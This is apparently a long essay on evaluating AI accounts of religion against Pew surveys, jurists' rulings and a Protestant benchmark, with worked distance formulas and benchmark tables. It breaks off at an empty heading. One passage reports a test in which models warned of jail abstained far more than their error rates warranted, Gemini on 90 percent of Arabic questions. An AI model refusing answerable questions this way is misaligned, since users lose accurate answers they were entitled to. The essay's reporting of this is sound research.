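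The philosophical account is not clearly Western, though. In Pew's data, the Buddhists closest to it on rebirth live in India, where only 18 percent of Buddhists believed in reincarnation in 2019 and 2020. Most Indian Buddhists belong to communities that followed B. R. Ambedkar, the lawyer and anti-caste campaigner who converted in 1956 and rejected the usual teaching on rebirth. American Buddhists are not especially sceptical. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent of them said that there is something spiritual beyond the natural world, compared with 47 percent of Buddhists in Thailand and South Korea. A tester who suspects a Western tilt has to show that the account resembles what Western Buddhists believe, not just what Western books say about Buddhism.

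### Islamic law, and who counts as a Muslim

Between 2008 and 2012, Pew surveyed 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries and territories and asked whether sharia, or Islamic law, should be the law of the land. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, support ranged from 8 percent in Azerbaijan to 99 percent in Afghanistan. Almost any claim about what Muslims in general want from the law is therefore wrong for some of these places.

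Recent surveys cover fewer countries but find a similar spread. Pew Research Center's *What role should religion play in Muslim- and Jewish-majority countries?* reports large majorities for making sharia the official law for Muslims in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Nigeria, and much lower support in Turkey and Israel. The Diplomat (2025) reports that support in Malaysia rose from 86 percent in 2022 to 93 percent in the newer survey.

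These figures vary widely with the wording of the question. In the older survey, 72 percent of Indonesian Muslims and 71 percent of Nigerian Muslims favoured making sharia official law, according to a summary in byFaith's *The World's Muslims*. But when Pew asked in another survey how much the Quran should influence national laws, less than a quarter of Indonesians said laws should follow it strictly, according to Middle East Transparent. Close to nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim, so even if only Muslims gave that answer, the share of Muslims who gave it could not have been much above 29 percent. In Nigeria, 52 percent of Muslims chose the strict option. A person can want Islamic law to have official standing, perhaps in marriage and inheritance, without wanting every law to follow the Quran strictly.

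All these questions measure political preferences. Researchers can use the answers to check a model's claim about what Muslims want from the state, but not its account of what Islamic law requires, which also depends on the school of law.

Pew's questions about membership come closer to an account of teaching. In 2022 it asked Muslims in five Asian countries whether a person can be "truly" Muslim under various conditions. These are the shares who said no:

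| A person cannot be truly Muslim if they | Indonesia | Malaysia | Singapore | Sri Lanka | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not believe in God | 91% | 95% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| drink alcohol | 91% | 98% | 86% | 83% | 89% |
| do not pray | 81% | 93% | 71% | 81% | 74% |
| never go to mosque | 70% | 78% | 53% | 82% | 66% |
| celebrate the Buddhist festival of Vesak | 90% | 81% | 65% | 50% | 94% |
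| make offerings to spirits of dead relatives | 71% | 77% | 77% | not asked | 10% |

Mainstream Sunni scholars hold that drinking alcohol is a sin but that the sinner remains a Muslim. A model that reported this view would seem to contradict the survey answers of more than eight in ten Muslims in every country on the list. But "truly Muslim" is looser than the legal question of whether a drinker remains a Muslim, and respondents may have meant that drinkers are bad Muslims. The tester therefore shouldn't mark the account wrong based on this item.

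Answers vary more by country in the last two rows. Nearly all Thai Muslims said that celebrating Vesak rules a person out of being Muslim, compared with half of Sri Lankan Muslims. For making offerings to the dead, 10 percent of Muslims in Thailand said the same, compared with 77 percent in neighbouring Malaysia. This gap could reflect local custom, or a translation that Thai respondents took to include prayers or charity on behalf of the dead.

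### Where the questions fit badly

Surveys cover only what their designers thought to ask. Many standard questions about religion, such as whether people believe in God, come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians Upend a Western Understanding of Religious Life* describes how relying on such questions led earlier surveys to miss much of what people in East Asia do. In Vietnam, about 48 percent of adults claim no religion, yet 96 percent had burned incense for their ancestors in the past year.

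The word "religion" is part of the problem. AsiaNews' *Religions declining in East Asia, but spirituality remains* explains, quoting Pew, that its equivalents in the region's languages suggest organised, hierarchical bodies such as Christian churches. The Pew Research Center therefore also asked whether people felt a personal connection to a Buddhist or Confucian "way of life". The choice of question affects who counts as an adherent, and therefore whose beliefs an AI's account is compared with. A tester who counts only people who name Buddhism as their religion leaves out others who keep its rites.

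The word "God" has a similar problem. Pew's translators in East Asia looked for the most generic term and left it undefined. A Taiwanese Buddhist who says yes may have the goddess of mercy in mind rather than a creator. The 87 percent figure therefore counts against the broader claim that Buddhists have no gods, but it doesn't refute an account that says Buddhism has no creator god.

Even the distinction between natural and supernatural may not apply in every country. In 2022, 71 percent of Thai Buddhists thought that unseen beings such as deities or spirits exist, but in 2024 only 47 percent said that there is something spiritual "beyond the natural world". This may be because many Thais regard spirits as part of nature.

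Asking Hindus about belief first may be a mistake. IDR's *How India thinks about religion* (2021) reports that 72 percent of Hindus in the Indian survey said a person who eats beef cannot be Hindu, while fewer said so of a person who doesn't believe in God. An account based only on doctrine would omit the rule about beef, the boundary that most Hindus care about.

Some gaps in the surveys come from limited access or respondents' reticence rather than question wording. China does not let foreign organisations run surveys on the mainland, and nobody can poll North Korea. A reference for "Buddhists" therefore leaves out tens of millions of people in China. Elsewhere, respondents may hold back. In four of the five places in the East Asian survey, between 16 and 30 percent of adults gave no answer about nirvana, the Buddhist term for release from rebirth. Nearly three in ten Japanese respondents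 gave no answer about karma. In a country where leaving Islam can be dangerous, a figure of 99 percent agreement probably includes some people who agreed out of caution.

### Putting a number on the difference

One survey percentage is enough to check a claim such as "most Hindus believe in karma". Comparing the full range of answers requires a measure of distance between the AI account and the survey, and both must give a share for each answer option.

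A tester can get shares from a model in two ways. The first is to ask directly what percentage of Indian Hindus would choose each survey option, which tests how accurately the model can report adherents' views. The second is to ask an ordinary question about Hinduism a hundred times and count how many of the accounts imply each option, which is closer to what users read. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it gives the right survey figures when asked for them but its ordinary answers don't reflect them.

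For options with no natural order, the usual measure is total variation distance. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the survey's shares, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the model's, then:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

The distance between two sets of shares runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Pew asked Hindus in India whether there is only one true way to interpret Hinduism. About 38 percent said there is only one, 47 percent said there is more than one, and 15 percent gave no clear answer. If 10 of a model's 100 accounts describe one true interpretation, 85 describe more than one and 5 do neither, the differences are 28, 38 and 10 points. The distance is half their sum, 38 points or 0.38, which means that 38 of the 100 accounts would have to change category to match the survey.

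Total variation distance ignores how far apart the options are, which matters when they form a scale. Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring the least total movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, with each share moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If the options are evenly spaced, the tester can calculate it by keeping a running total of each set of shares from one end of the scale and adding up the absolute differences between the two totals at each step.

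Among Malaysian Buddhists in 2022, for example, 22 percent were absolutely certain that God exists, 43 percent were fairly certain, 17 percent were less certain and 18 percent did not believe. Suppose two models each misplace 20 percentage points. Model A moves them from "fairly certain" to "less certain", and Model B moves them from "absolutely certain" to "do not believe". The total variation distance is 0.20 for both, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.20 for Model A, which moved the points one step, and 0.60 for Model B, which moved them three. Dividing by three, the largest possible number of steps, converts these distances to about 0.07 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

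Model B's account is clearly worse, but only the second measure shows this. That measure requires an assumption about how far apart the answer options are. The step from "less certain" to "do not believe" is arguably bigger than the step from "absolutely" to "fairly" certain, and a tester who thinks so should set the distances accordingly before looking at any answers.

### Which countries would add up to this account?

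Distances to single countries can show that an account is nearer to Thailand than to Sri Lanka. A tester can also look for the blend of countries that comes closest to the account. Each country gets a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The blend's share for each answer is the weighted average of the countries' shares. A computer finds the weights that minimize the total distance between the blend and the account over all the survey items. With either distance, this is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software solves exactly.

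On a yes-or-no item, total variation distance is the gap between the two percentages. Suppose that, for the four items in the Buddhist table, a model puts belief in God at 61 percent of Buddhists, belief in unseen beings at 75 percent, belief in karma at 92.5 percent and the importance of merit at 52 percent. An equal mix of Thailand and Singapore reproduces these numbers exactly, and no other mix of the five countries does. With fewer items, many mixes would fit equally well, so a tester who adds countries also needs to add items.

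A strongly philosophical account might imply 20 percent for God, 30 for unseen beings, 80 for karma and 30 for merit. Thailand alone then becomes the best fit, but it misses by 22, 41, 15 and 32 points, an average of 27.5. No blend can do better, because every country in the table is above the account on every item, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest country. The remaining distance shows that the model describes none of the five countries, although the weights alone would suggest that it describes Thai Buddhism.

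To check for Western tilt, the tester can add Buddhists in the United States and Europe to the pool and run the fit again. If these groups take most of the weight and the leftover distance falls sharply, that is good evidence of tilt, because only a small share of the world's Buddhists live there. If the distance stays large, the account probably comes from books rather than from any population. Sampling error can shift the weights considerably, most of all for the smallest groups, so the tester should redraw each country's survey sample at random many times and report how much the weights change.

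### What studies of models have found

The first large comparisons between models and polls measured opinions. In 2023 Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew's polls of Americans and used Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Tuning had moved models towards the views of liberal and well-educated Americans, and frequent worshippers were among the groups the models matched poorly. GlobalOpinionQA, from researchers at Anthropic the same year, extended the comparison to other countries. By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country, the answers moved closer to those of people there, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. This shift resembles the gap between a default answer and a named answer, but neither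 study asked models to describe a religion.

Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, found that an older OpenAI model made people sound more traditional than they are, whereas some other early results pointed in a secular direction. They prompted the model to answer as a person of a given age, sex and nationality, then used a second model to score the text against World Values Survey items, including the importance of God. The exaggeration was greatest for the Czech Republic and Japan, the most secular countries on the list. The comparison is rough because it sets a classifier's scores for free text against survey answers on a numbered scale. Still, a model may exaggerate believers' piety when it describes them from outside, even if the answers it gives as itself sound secular.

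The most systematic study is Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, which combined 20 datasets, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA among them, and asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered. Its score starts from total variation distance and compares the model with a guess that gives every option an equal share:

Score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ equal guess's distance)

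A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model no better than guessing equal shares for every option scores 0. On the Hindu question above, a guess of one-third for each option is about 18 points from the survey. The invented accounts were 38 points away, so they would score about −107. The team's published scores instead use the average distance across a dataset as the divisor, which keeps single items from producing such extremes. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and most scored under 20.

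Hu and colleagues then asked five of the stronger models to predict the answers of particular groups instead of the whole population. Scores fell most, by 9.91 points, for groups defined by how religious people are or how often they practise, compared with 4.83 points for groups defined by religious affiliation and 1.24 for men and women. So the models had more trouble with the difference between devout and lapsed members than with the difference between religions. An account of "what Muslims believe" that does not distinguish devout from lapsed Muslims will misdescribe one group or the other.

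These drops are probably upper limits, because the team picked questions on which groups disagreed most. The group tests also draw on surveys of Africa, Europe, Latin America and the United States, plus one international programme, so they provide little evidence about Hindus and Buddhists in Asia. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores closely tracked performance on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so current models probably do better.

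The study also bears on how a tilt could arise. Tuning improved predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where opinion was widely spread. The crossover came at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. Belief in karma among Cambodian Buddhists, at 97 percent, scores about 0.2, and the question asking Hindus about one or many true interpretations scores about 0.9. If the pattern holds for accounts of religion, tuned models should be reliable on beliefs that nearly all adherents share and tend to give a single answer where adherents are divided.

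Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models religious beliefs from an earlier experiment and asked how confident they were that each was true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The people in that experiment had averaged 5.39. The models averaged between 2.10 and 3.38 when answering as themselves, but came within about 0.3 points of the human average when told to answer as a particular participant. That average is high partly because people were rating beliefs they already held, so the gap is weak evidence of how models compare with the general public. A model with low confidence in a belief can still describe it accurately.

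Guan found that models separated spiritual from natural knowledge more sharply than people did. In one test, people found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, while most models found the spiritual leader more credible. Guan didn't ask about Buddhism, but a model that treats spirits as separate from the natural world could easily leave them out of an account of Buddhist practice, even though many Thai Buddhists may see them as part of that world.

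## Which school of Islamic law a model gives when none is named

To check a model's account of what Islamic law requires, a tester has to consult jurists, because surveys of Muslims show only what believers want from the law. Most jurists work within a school, or *madhhab*, which is a tradition of legal reasoning with its own authorities, textbooks and methods. Where the schools disagree, a model that answers "What does Islam say about this?" with a single ruling presents some schools' position as that of the whole religion.

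### Why one question can have several correct rulings

Four schools dominate Sunni Islam, the religion's larger branch, each named after a jurist of the eighth or ninth century. The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia, the Maliki in North and West Africa, and the Shafi'i in Southeast Asia and East Africa. The Hanbali school, the smallest of the four, prevails in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Most Shia Muslims are Twelvers, who regard a line of twelve imams as Muhammad's rightful successors. They follow the Ja'fari school, named after the sixth imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq. Ibadis, who belong to neither branch, have their own school and live mainly in Oman, with smaller communities in North and East Africa.

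All these schools draw on the Qur'an and on hadith, which are reports of what Muhammad said and did, but Sunni and Shia jurists rely on different hadith collections. Even jurists who accept the same report may disagree about whether it sets a general rule and how far to extend it by analogy. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the four Sunni schools have equal standing within the tradition, so a question on which they differ has more than one correct answer.

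The Sunni schools disagree, for example, about the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad once prayed for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia, who had died there. According to *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), Hanafi and Maliki jurists treat this as a privilege of the Prophet's and hold that the law does not prescribe such a prayer for anyone else. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists hold that it does, citing two authentic hadiths and arguing that a claim of special privilege needs evidence. The statement "Islam does not prescribe this prayer" is therefore accurate for only two of the four Sunni schools.

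### Telling selection from ignorance

A tester can find out whether a model favours one school, and why, in four steps:

1. Collect questions on which the schools differ, with each school's ruling from a reference that its own jurists accept.
2. Ask each question many times without naming a school, and record which school's ruling comes back or whether the answer sets out several.
3. Ask again, naming each school in turn, and check each answer against that school's ruling.
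4. Compare the default answers with the named answers, question by question.

Suppose a model always replies, when no school is named, that there is no funeral prayer for an absent person. It may never have learned the Shafi'i and Hanbali ruling, which allows the prayer. But if it gives that ruling correctly when the question names those schools, it can produce both rulings and is selecting one by default. This selection need not be intentional, since the model may be repeating the ruling that was most common in its training text.

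If the model answers wrongly when a school is named, the comparison can't separate the two explanations, so the tester should calculate default preferences only from questions on which the model gets every school right. The two explanations call for different remedies. A model that can't state Maliki rulings correctly needs better training text or a library to search. If it can state them but leaves them out, an instruction to mention the school may be enough.

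Researchers often publish totals instead of answers to each question. A rough check is still possible, by working out how often each school would appear if the model picked schools at random and lost some answers to ignorance:

expected share for a school = accuracy when that school is named ÷ sum of the accuracies for all schools

A default share far above this figure suggests selection.

Schools often share a ruling, as the Hanafis and Malikis do on the funeral prayer, so the tester needs questions on which one school differs from the rest. Other answers match no school. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Ansari* that as recently as mid-2025 ChatGPT called washing the knees a preferred step in ablution, the washing before prayer. No Qur'anic verse, hadith or school supports this, so it is an ordinary error and not evidence of a preference between schools.

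Naming a school in the question can also lead a model to give a convincing but unfounded answer. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) asked models about the methods of a famous Hanafi work but called it a "major Maliki work". Weaker models analysed it as a Maliki text. A fluent answer labelled with the requested school is therefore not evidence of knowledge until the tester has checked it.

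None of the three main tests uses the full design. Every question in FiqhQA, the test by Atif and colleagues, names a school. Questions in IslamicLegalBench are mostly about particular books and often name the school. IslamicMMLU has some questions that name a school and some that don't, but no question appears in both forms.

### Results when the question names a school

FiqhQA (*fiqh* is Arabic for jurisprudence) has 120 questions, mostly about worship, with some on marriage and divorce. Atif and colleagues took the rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference on the four Sunni schools. Each question has an answer for each school in two languages, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. A model judge rated each model's answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best of the six models.

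| Model | Language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

The other three, Allam, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, are small models. They averaged 15 to 24 percent in English and under 10 percent in Arabic.

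In English, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on Hanafi law than on Maliki law, a gap too large to attribute to chance with 120 questions per school. Gemini had a 16-point gap by Atif and colleagues' figures, although they write that it had no such disparity. They suspect that GPT-4o did better on Hanafi law because the web has more Hanafi material, on sites such as IslamQA.org. Another possible explanation is that the Hanafi reference answers are more accurate than the others, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes.

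All six models did worse in Arabic, even though the team prepared the questions in Arabic before translating them. The drop is probably real but smaller than it looks. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 46 to 28 percent, but its share of wrong answers rose only from 17 to 19 percent. Most of the difference came from answers the judge rated "partly correct", a rating it could also give to correct answers with extra information. Human graders also agreed with one another less in Arabic, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.82 in English, where 1 is perfect agreement.

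In this study, GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers from the encyclopedia's rulings, took the test, and judged the results. Native Arabic speakers reviewed the drafts, and human graders checked a tenth of the judgements, but GPT-4o may still have favoured answers phrased like its own.

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models admit that they don't know an answer. They reran a tenth of the questions with a warning to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, or "you will go to jail". Gemini then abstained on 20 percent of the English questions and 90 percent of the Arabic ones. This was excessive in Arabic, where only 23 percent of its answers had been wrong without any warning. GPT-4o never abstained in English and got about 45 percent wrong. Under a stricter warning, it abstained on 38 percent of the Arabic questions and still got 30 percent wrong. When a question names no school,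 "I don't know" is often the wrong reply, because a model that knows all four rulings should explain that the answer depends on the school.

IslamicMMLU is much larger, with 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Qur'an, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on jurisprudence. The legal questions come from an encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools by the Egyptian scholar Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. Language models extracted 2,163 rulings from it and wrote the questions. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of them and approved 207. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026. Average accuracy across the three subjects ranged from 39.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 93.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. On jurisprudence alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.2 percent and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

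GPT-4o chose the right option for 78.5 percent of IslamicMMLU's legal questions, but only 28 percent of its answers to FiqhQA's open questions in Arabic were fully correct. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but a model can evidently recognise many rulings that it would not state fully and correctly unaided. GPT-4o's advantage on Hanafi law in FiqhQA did not appear in IslamicMMLU, where it was least accurate on Hanafi questions, at 75.9 percent, and most accurate on Hanbali ones, at 83.7 percent. The advantage in FiqhQA was also small in Arabic, which fits the theory that English-language websites produced it.

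IslamicLegalBench has 718 questions in English, based on 38 legal texts that span seven schools and 1,200 years. Elmahjub and colleagues gave them to nine models in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers, and two experts in Islamic law separately graded a sample of 140. The study defines hallucination more broadly than usual, counting every incorrect answer as well as partly correct answers with invented details. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, had the most correct answers, at 67.65 percent, and a hallucination rate of 21.25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind with 65.63 percent correct and a hallucination rate of 19.18 percent. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 30.96 percent correct and hallucinated in 57.44 percent of its answers.

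GPT-5's score of 68 percent is an average over 13 types of task, all weighted equally. The five questions that compare schools therefore count as much as the 267 yes-or-no questions about whether a certain book covers a certain topic. One more correct answer among those five would raise a model's overall score by 1.5 points, most of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score 77 percent, with 553 of 718 correct. That isn't a better measure of legal knowledge, because even Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent of the yes-or-no questions right when given examples to follow.

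Much of IslamicLegalBench tests knowledge of legal literature, such as who wrote a book or which other jurists it cites. FiqhQA's questions are closer to an ordinary account of teaching. The models did worst on tasks that required exact details, such as listing the conditions for a valid contract, and better when they could explain the general reason for a rule. A model could therefore explain a school's reasoning well and still get details of its ruling wrong.

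### Results when no school is named

IslamicMMLU includes 800 legal questions that name no school and offer four options, each the correct ruling of a different Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school's ruling about 25 percent of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues found that the models did not all favor the same school. Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost evenly. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6 percent of the time, and models built mainly for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32 to 33 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to divide their choices more evenly.

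The same paper gives accuracy on questions tagged with a particular school, so a partial comparison of default and named answers is possible:

| Model | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Preference with no school named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 87.1% | almost none |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 84.3% | Hanbali, 35.6% |
| Fanar | 67.5% | 76.9% | 76.1% | 78.7% | Hanafi, 32–33% (figure for Arabic-focused models) |

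If the choice depended only on knowledge, the formula above predicts that GPT-5.1 would choose the Hanbali ruling about 26 percent of the time, well below the observed 35.6 percent. Fanar would choose the Hanafi ruling about 23 percent of the time. Fanar is least accurate on Hanafi law, so ignorance of the other schools is a poor explanation for a Hanafi preference. Based on these figures, selection seems to explain both models' preferences.

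The published statistics are inconsistent, however. GPT-5.1's share of 35.6 percent in 800 answers implies a chi-squared value, a measure of distance from an even split, of at least 48. Yet Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, showed a significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. Both could be true only if the test for GPT-5.1 used fewer than about 250 answers. The Arabic-focused models have the same problem, since even 32 percent of 800 answers implies a value of about 21. Until someone publishes the counts, the size of these preferences is uncertain.

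A second difficulty is that the answer options can be nearly identical. One question asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option is that the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. The other three all say, in slightly different words, that the marriage is invalid. If a model answers that it is invalid, its choice among those three reveals little about which school it favors. A model that treats the question as an exam might even rule out the three equivalent options because they can't all be right, and pick the Hanafi one. If many questions have this pattern, the results could show an apparent Hanafi preference.

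Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic-focused models learned from text from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. This is doubtful, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali.

The models also had to answer with a single letter, so none could reply that the schools differ. This matters for Ansari, an Islamic assistant that searches religious texts before it answers, because its developers instruct it to present the main positions fairly and not to declare one legitimate position correct. Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari led the IslamicMMLU leaderboard in May 2026 with 94.2 percent, and that the leaderboard also showed it leaning towards the Shafi'i school. Without the single-letter format, Ansari might well set out all four rulings for a real user.

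Open questions are closer to ordinary use. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) collected six AI systems' answers to questions such as "What breaks wudu?" (wudu is ritual washing). The systems performed substantially worse on jurisprudence and on topics where the schools differ than on the Qur'an or ethics. The researchers rated how well the systems handled differences between schools, but measuring a default would also require recording which school's ruling each answer gave.

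No test here has yet asked models the same open-ended questions with and without naming a school, in both English and Arabic. Testing in English matters because FiqhQA found the largest Hanafi advantage in that language, while IslamicMMLU measured preferences only in Arabic. Newer models have also replaced most of those in these studies. FiqhQA's best model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, while the other two tests included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

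### Shia, Ibadi and Ahmadi positions

There is little evidence on schools outside the Sunni four. Of the three main tests, only IslamicLegalBench includes Shia law. Four of its 38 texts are Twelver (Ja'fari) and three are Zaydi, from a Shia school found mainly in Yemen. Another two are from the Zahiri school, a literalist tradition with few followers today. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that fewer Shia and Zahiri works exist in machine-readable form. They publish no scores by school, so their results can't show whether models know Ja'fari law less well than Hanafi law.

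Researchers working in Persian have done more with Shia material. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a general test of Persian language models, includes questions on the law and beliefs of Islam, "particularly the Shia branch". It is also meant to detect bias towards other sects and religions. *FARSIQA* (2025) describes a Persian question-answering system whose sources include WikiShia, an encyclopedia of Shia Islam. A system built on such sources might default to Ja'fari rulings, which would be reasonable for most users in Iran but misleading for a Sunni user who didn't know where the answers came from.

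FiqhQA, IslamicMMLU and IslamicLegalBench contain no Ibadi or Ahmadi texts. Ahmadis, whose movement began in nineteenth-century Punjab, consider themselves Muslims, but many other Muslims disagree because of what Ahmadis believe about their founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad. The dispute is mainly about doctrine, so adding Ahmadi legal rulings would not capture it. A tester would need to ask about prophethood and check the answers against Ahmadi documents.

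An obvious objection to IslamicMMLU's results is that the test uses only Sunni sources. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge this, estimate that it leaves out about 15 percent of Muslims, and plan to add Shia law. The restriction doesn't undermine the comparison among the four Sunni schools. But because every option in the test is Sunni, it can't detect what may be the most common default, which is to give a Sunni answer to a question about Islam. A wider test could also change the interpretation of answers to the guardian question. Twelver jurists generally let a previously married woman arrange her own marriage, so an answer that looks Hanafi could equally be Ja'fari.

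### Whether a one-school answer is a fault

The four schools differ in size, so a model that gives the largest school's ruling will be right for more users than one that chooses at random. An even split of 25 percent each is therefore a convenient statistical baseline but a questionable target. The Hanafi school is the largest by most estimates, which could justify a Hanafi default but not GPT-5.1's apparent preference for the Hanbali school, the smallest of the four. That preference also suggests that models don't always favour the majority.

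A school's worldwide size is a poor guide to which school the person asking follows. A Moroccan user most likely comes from a Maliki background and an Indonesian user from a Shafi'i one. Naming the school in the answer solves most of the problem. "In the Hanafi school the marriage is valid, but the other Sunni schools require a guardian" is only slightly longer than the bare Hanafi ruling. Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who recommend that AI systems either state their legal tradition or draw on several. Ansari's published instructions identify it as Sunni, but a label helps users only if it appears in the answer. Giving one school's ruling without a label is an omission, at least when the disagreement affects what a person should do, while a label makes it a choice of emphasis.

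Many jurists would object to the exercise because they think nobody can give a proper ruling without knowing the questioner. Elmahjub and colleagues cite the medieval jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, who argued that the same legal principle can lead to different outcomes in different circumstances. They also report that Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots to issue fatwas, which are jurists' answers to particular questions.

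Atif and colleagues avoid much of this objection by testing only rulings, meaning a school's established positions, and leaving out fatwas, which depend more on context. A model can accurately report that Shafi'i jurists prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person without knowing who is asking. But even established positions need careful wording. Hanafi jurists distinguish *wajib*, a term for a duty, from *fard*, or obligatory, while other schools treat the two as synonyms. A judge that overlooks this could mark a correct answer wrong.

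The objection is much stronger when someone asks what to do. Kadous and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 conversations with Ansari and found that questions about practice, such as what to do about anaesthesia while fasting, rivalled those about understanding Islam. JaleesBench, a separate benchmark, examines how an assistant's counsel affects the user. Even when the aim is only to describe the law, the best first response to a practical question may be to ask which school the person follows. Neither a single-letter test nor one that compares one reply with one reference answer gives credit for that. To reward it, a tester would have to reply with a school and then score the model's answer for that school.

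## Protestant scholars and church documents as the standard

Protestants share a Bible of 66 books, but no catechism or interpretive authority binds them all. Lutherans have the Book of Concord, Presbyterians the Westminster Standards and Southern Baptists the Baptist Faith and Message, and each binds only the churches that adopt it. Anyone checking an AI account of Protestant teaching therefore has to choose a standard first. At least four groups have done so since 2025, each in a different way, and their scores depend heavily on the choice.

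### Seven graders from one wing of Protestantism

The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches in the Reformed tradition, published its test in September 2025. In *AI Christian Benchmark*, Graham describes how his team asked the free versions of seven AI platforms seven of the most-googled questions about Christianity, without giving them any information about the user. Seven scholars edited a marking guide for each question and graded the responses by hand, out of 100.

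A score of 65 or more means an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants share. A score of 80 or more means the answer reflects the "gospel-centrality" of the Coalition's foundation documents and of historic Protestant confessions.

| Platform | Jesus's identity | The gospel | God's existence | Why God allows suffering | The resurrection | Whether Jesus really lived | The Bible's reliability | Overall |
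|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 53 | 76 | 63 | 63 | 70 | 74 | 55 | 64 |
| Perplexity | 61 | 63 | 65 | 69 | 61 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 81 | 55 | 68 | 52 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 70 | 51 | 64 | 55 | 48 | 65 | 59 |
| Grok 4 | 43 | 56 | 61 | 47 | 61 | 52 | 44 | 52 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51 | 67 | 54 | 48 | 43 | 48 | 44 | 50 |
| Llama 3.7 | 43 | 52 | 26 | 41 | 36 | 33 | 48 | 40 |

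No platform reached 65 overall. Of the 49 scores for single questions, 11 reached 65 and only one, Gemini's 81 for "What is the gospel?", reached 80. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the scores are now more useful for judging the standard than for choosing a chatbot.

The scale combines two standards that should be separate. A Catholic or Orthodox bishop could write an answer that fits the Nicene Creed fully and still score below 80, because the top fifth of the scale is reserved for one kind of Protestantism. The lower threshold is also hard to interpret on some questions, because the Creed has no clause on topics such as whether the Bible is historically reliable or why God allows suffering. The graders must have used something else to decide what counted as a Nicene answer.

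Graham calls the graders diverse, but their expertise varies much more than their church ties. They include a New Testament scholar, a classicist, a specialist in ancient languages and a theologian who writes about science. Hans Madueme is an elder in the Presbyterian Church in America, Mary Hannah works for a Presbyterian church in Memphis, and Michael Kruger teaches at Reformed Theological Seminary and is a past president of the Evangelical Theological Society. None of the seven biographies mentions a post at a Catholic, Orthodox or Pentecostal institution, or in a mainline Protestant denomination (an older and usually more liberal body, such as the Episcopal Church).

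These scholars are a good reference for what Reformed evangelicals teach, but a weaker one for Christianity as a whole. Graham asks how well AI models reflect the views of a father in Lagos or a grandmother in São Paulo, but all seven graders' biographies list posts only in the United States and Britain.

### What a low score means

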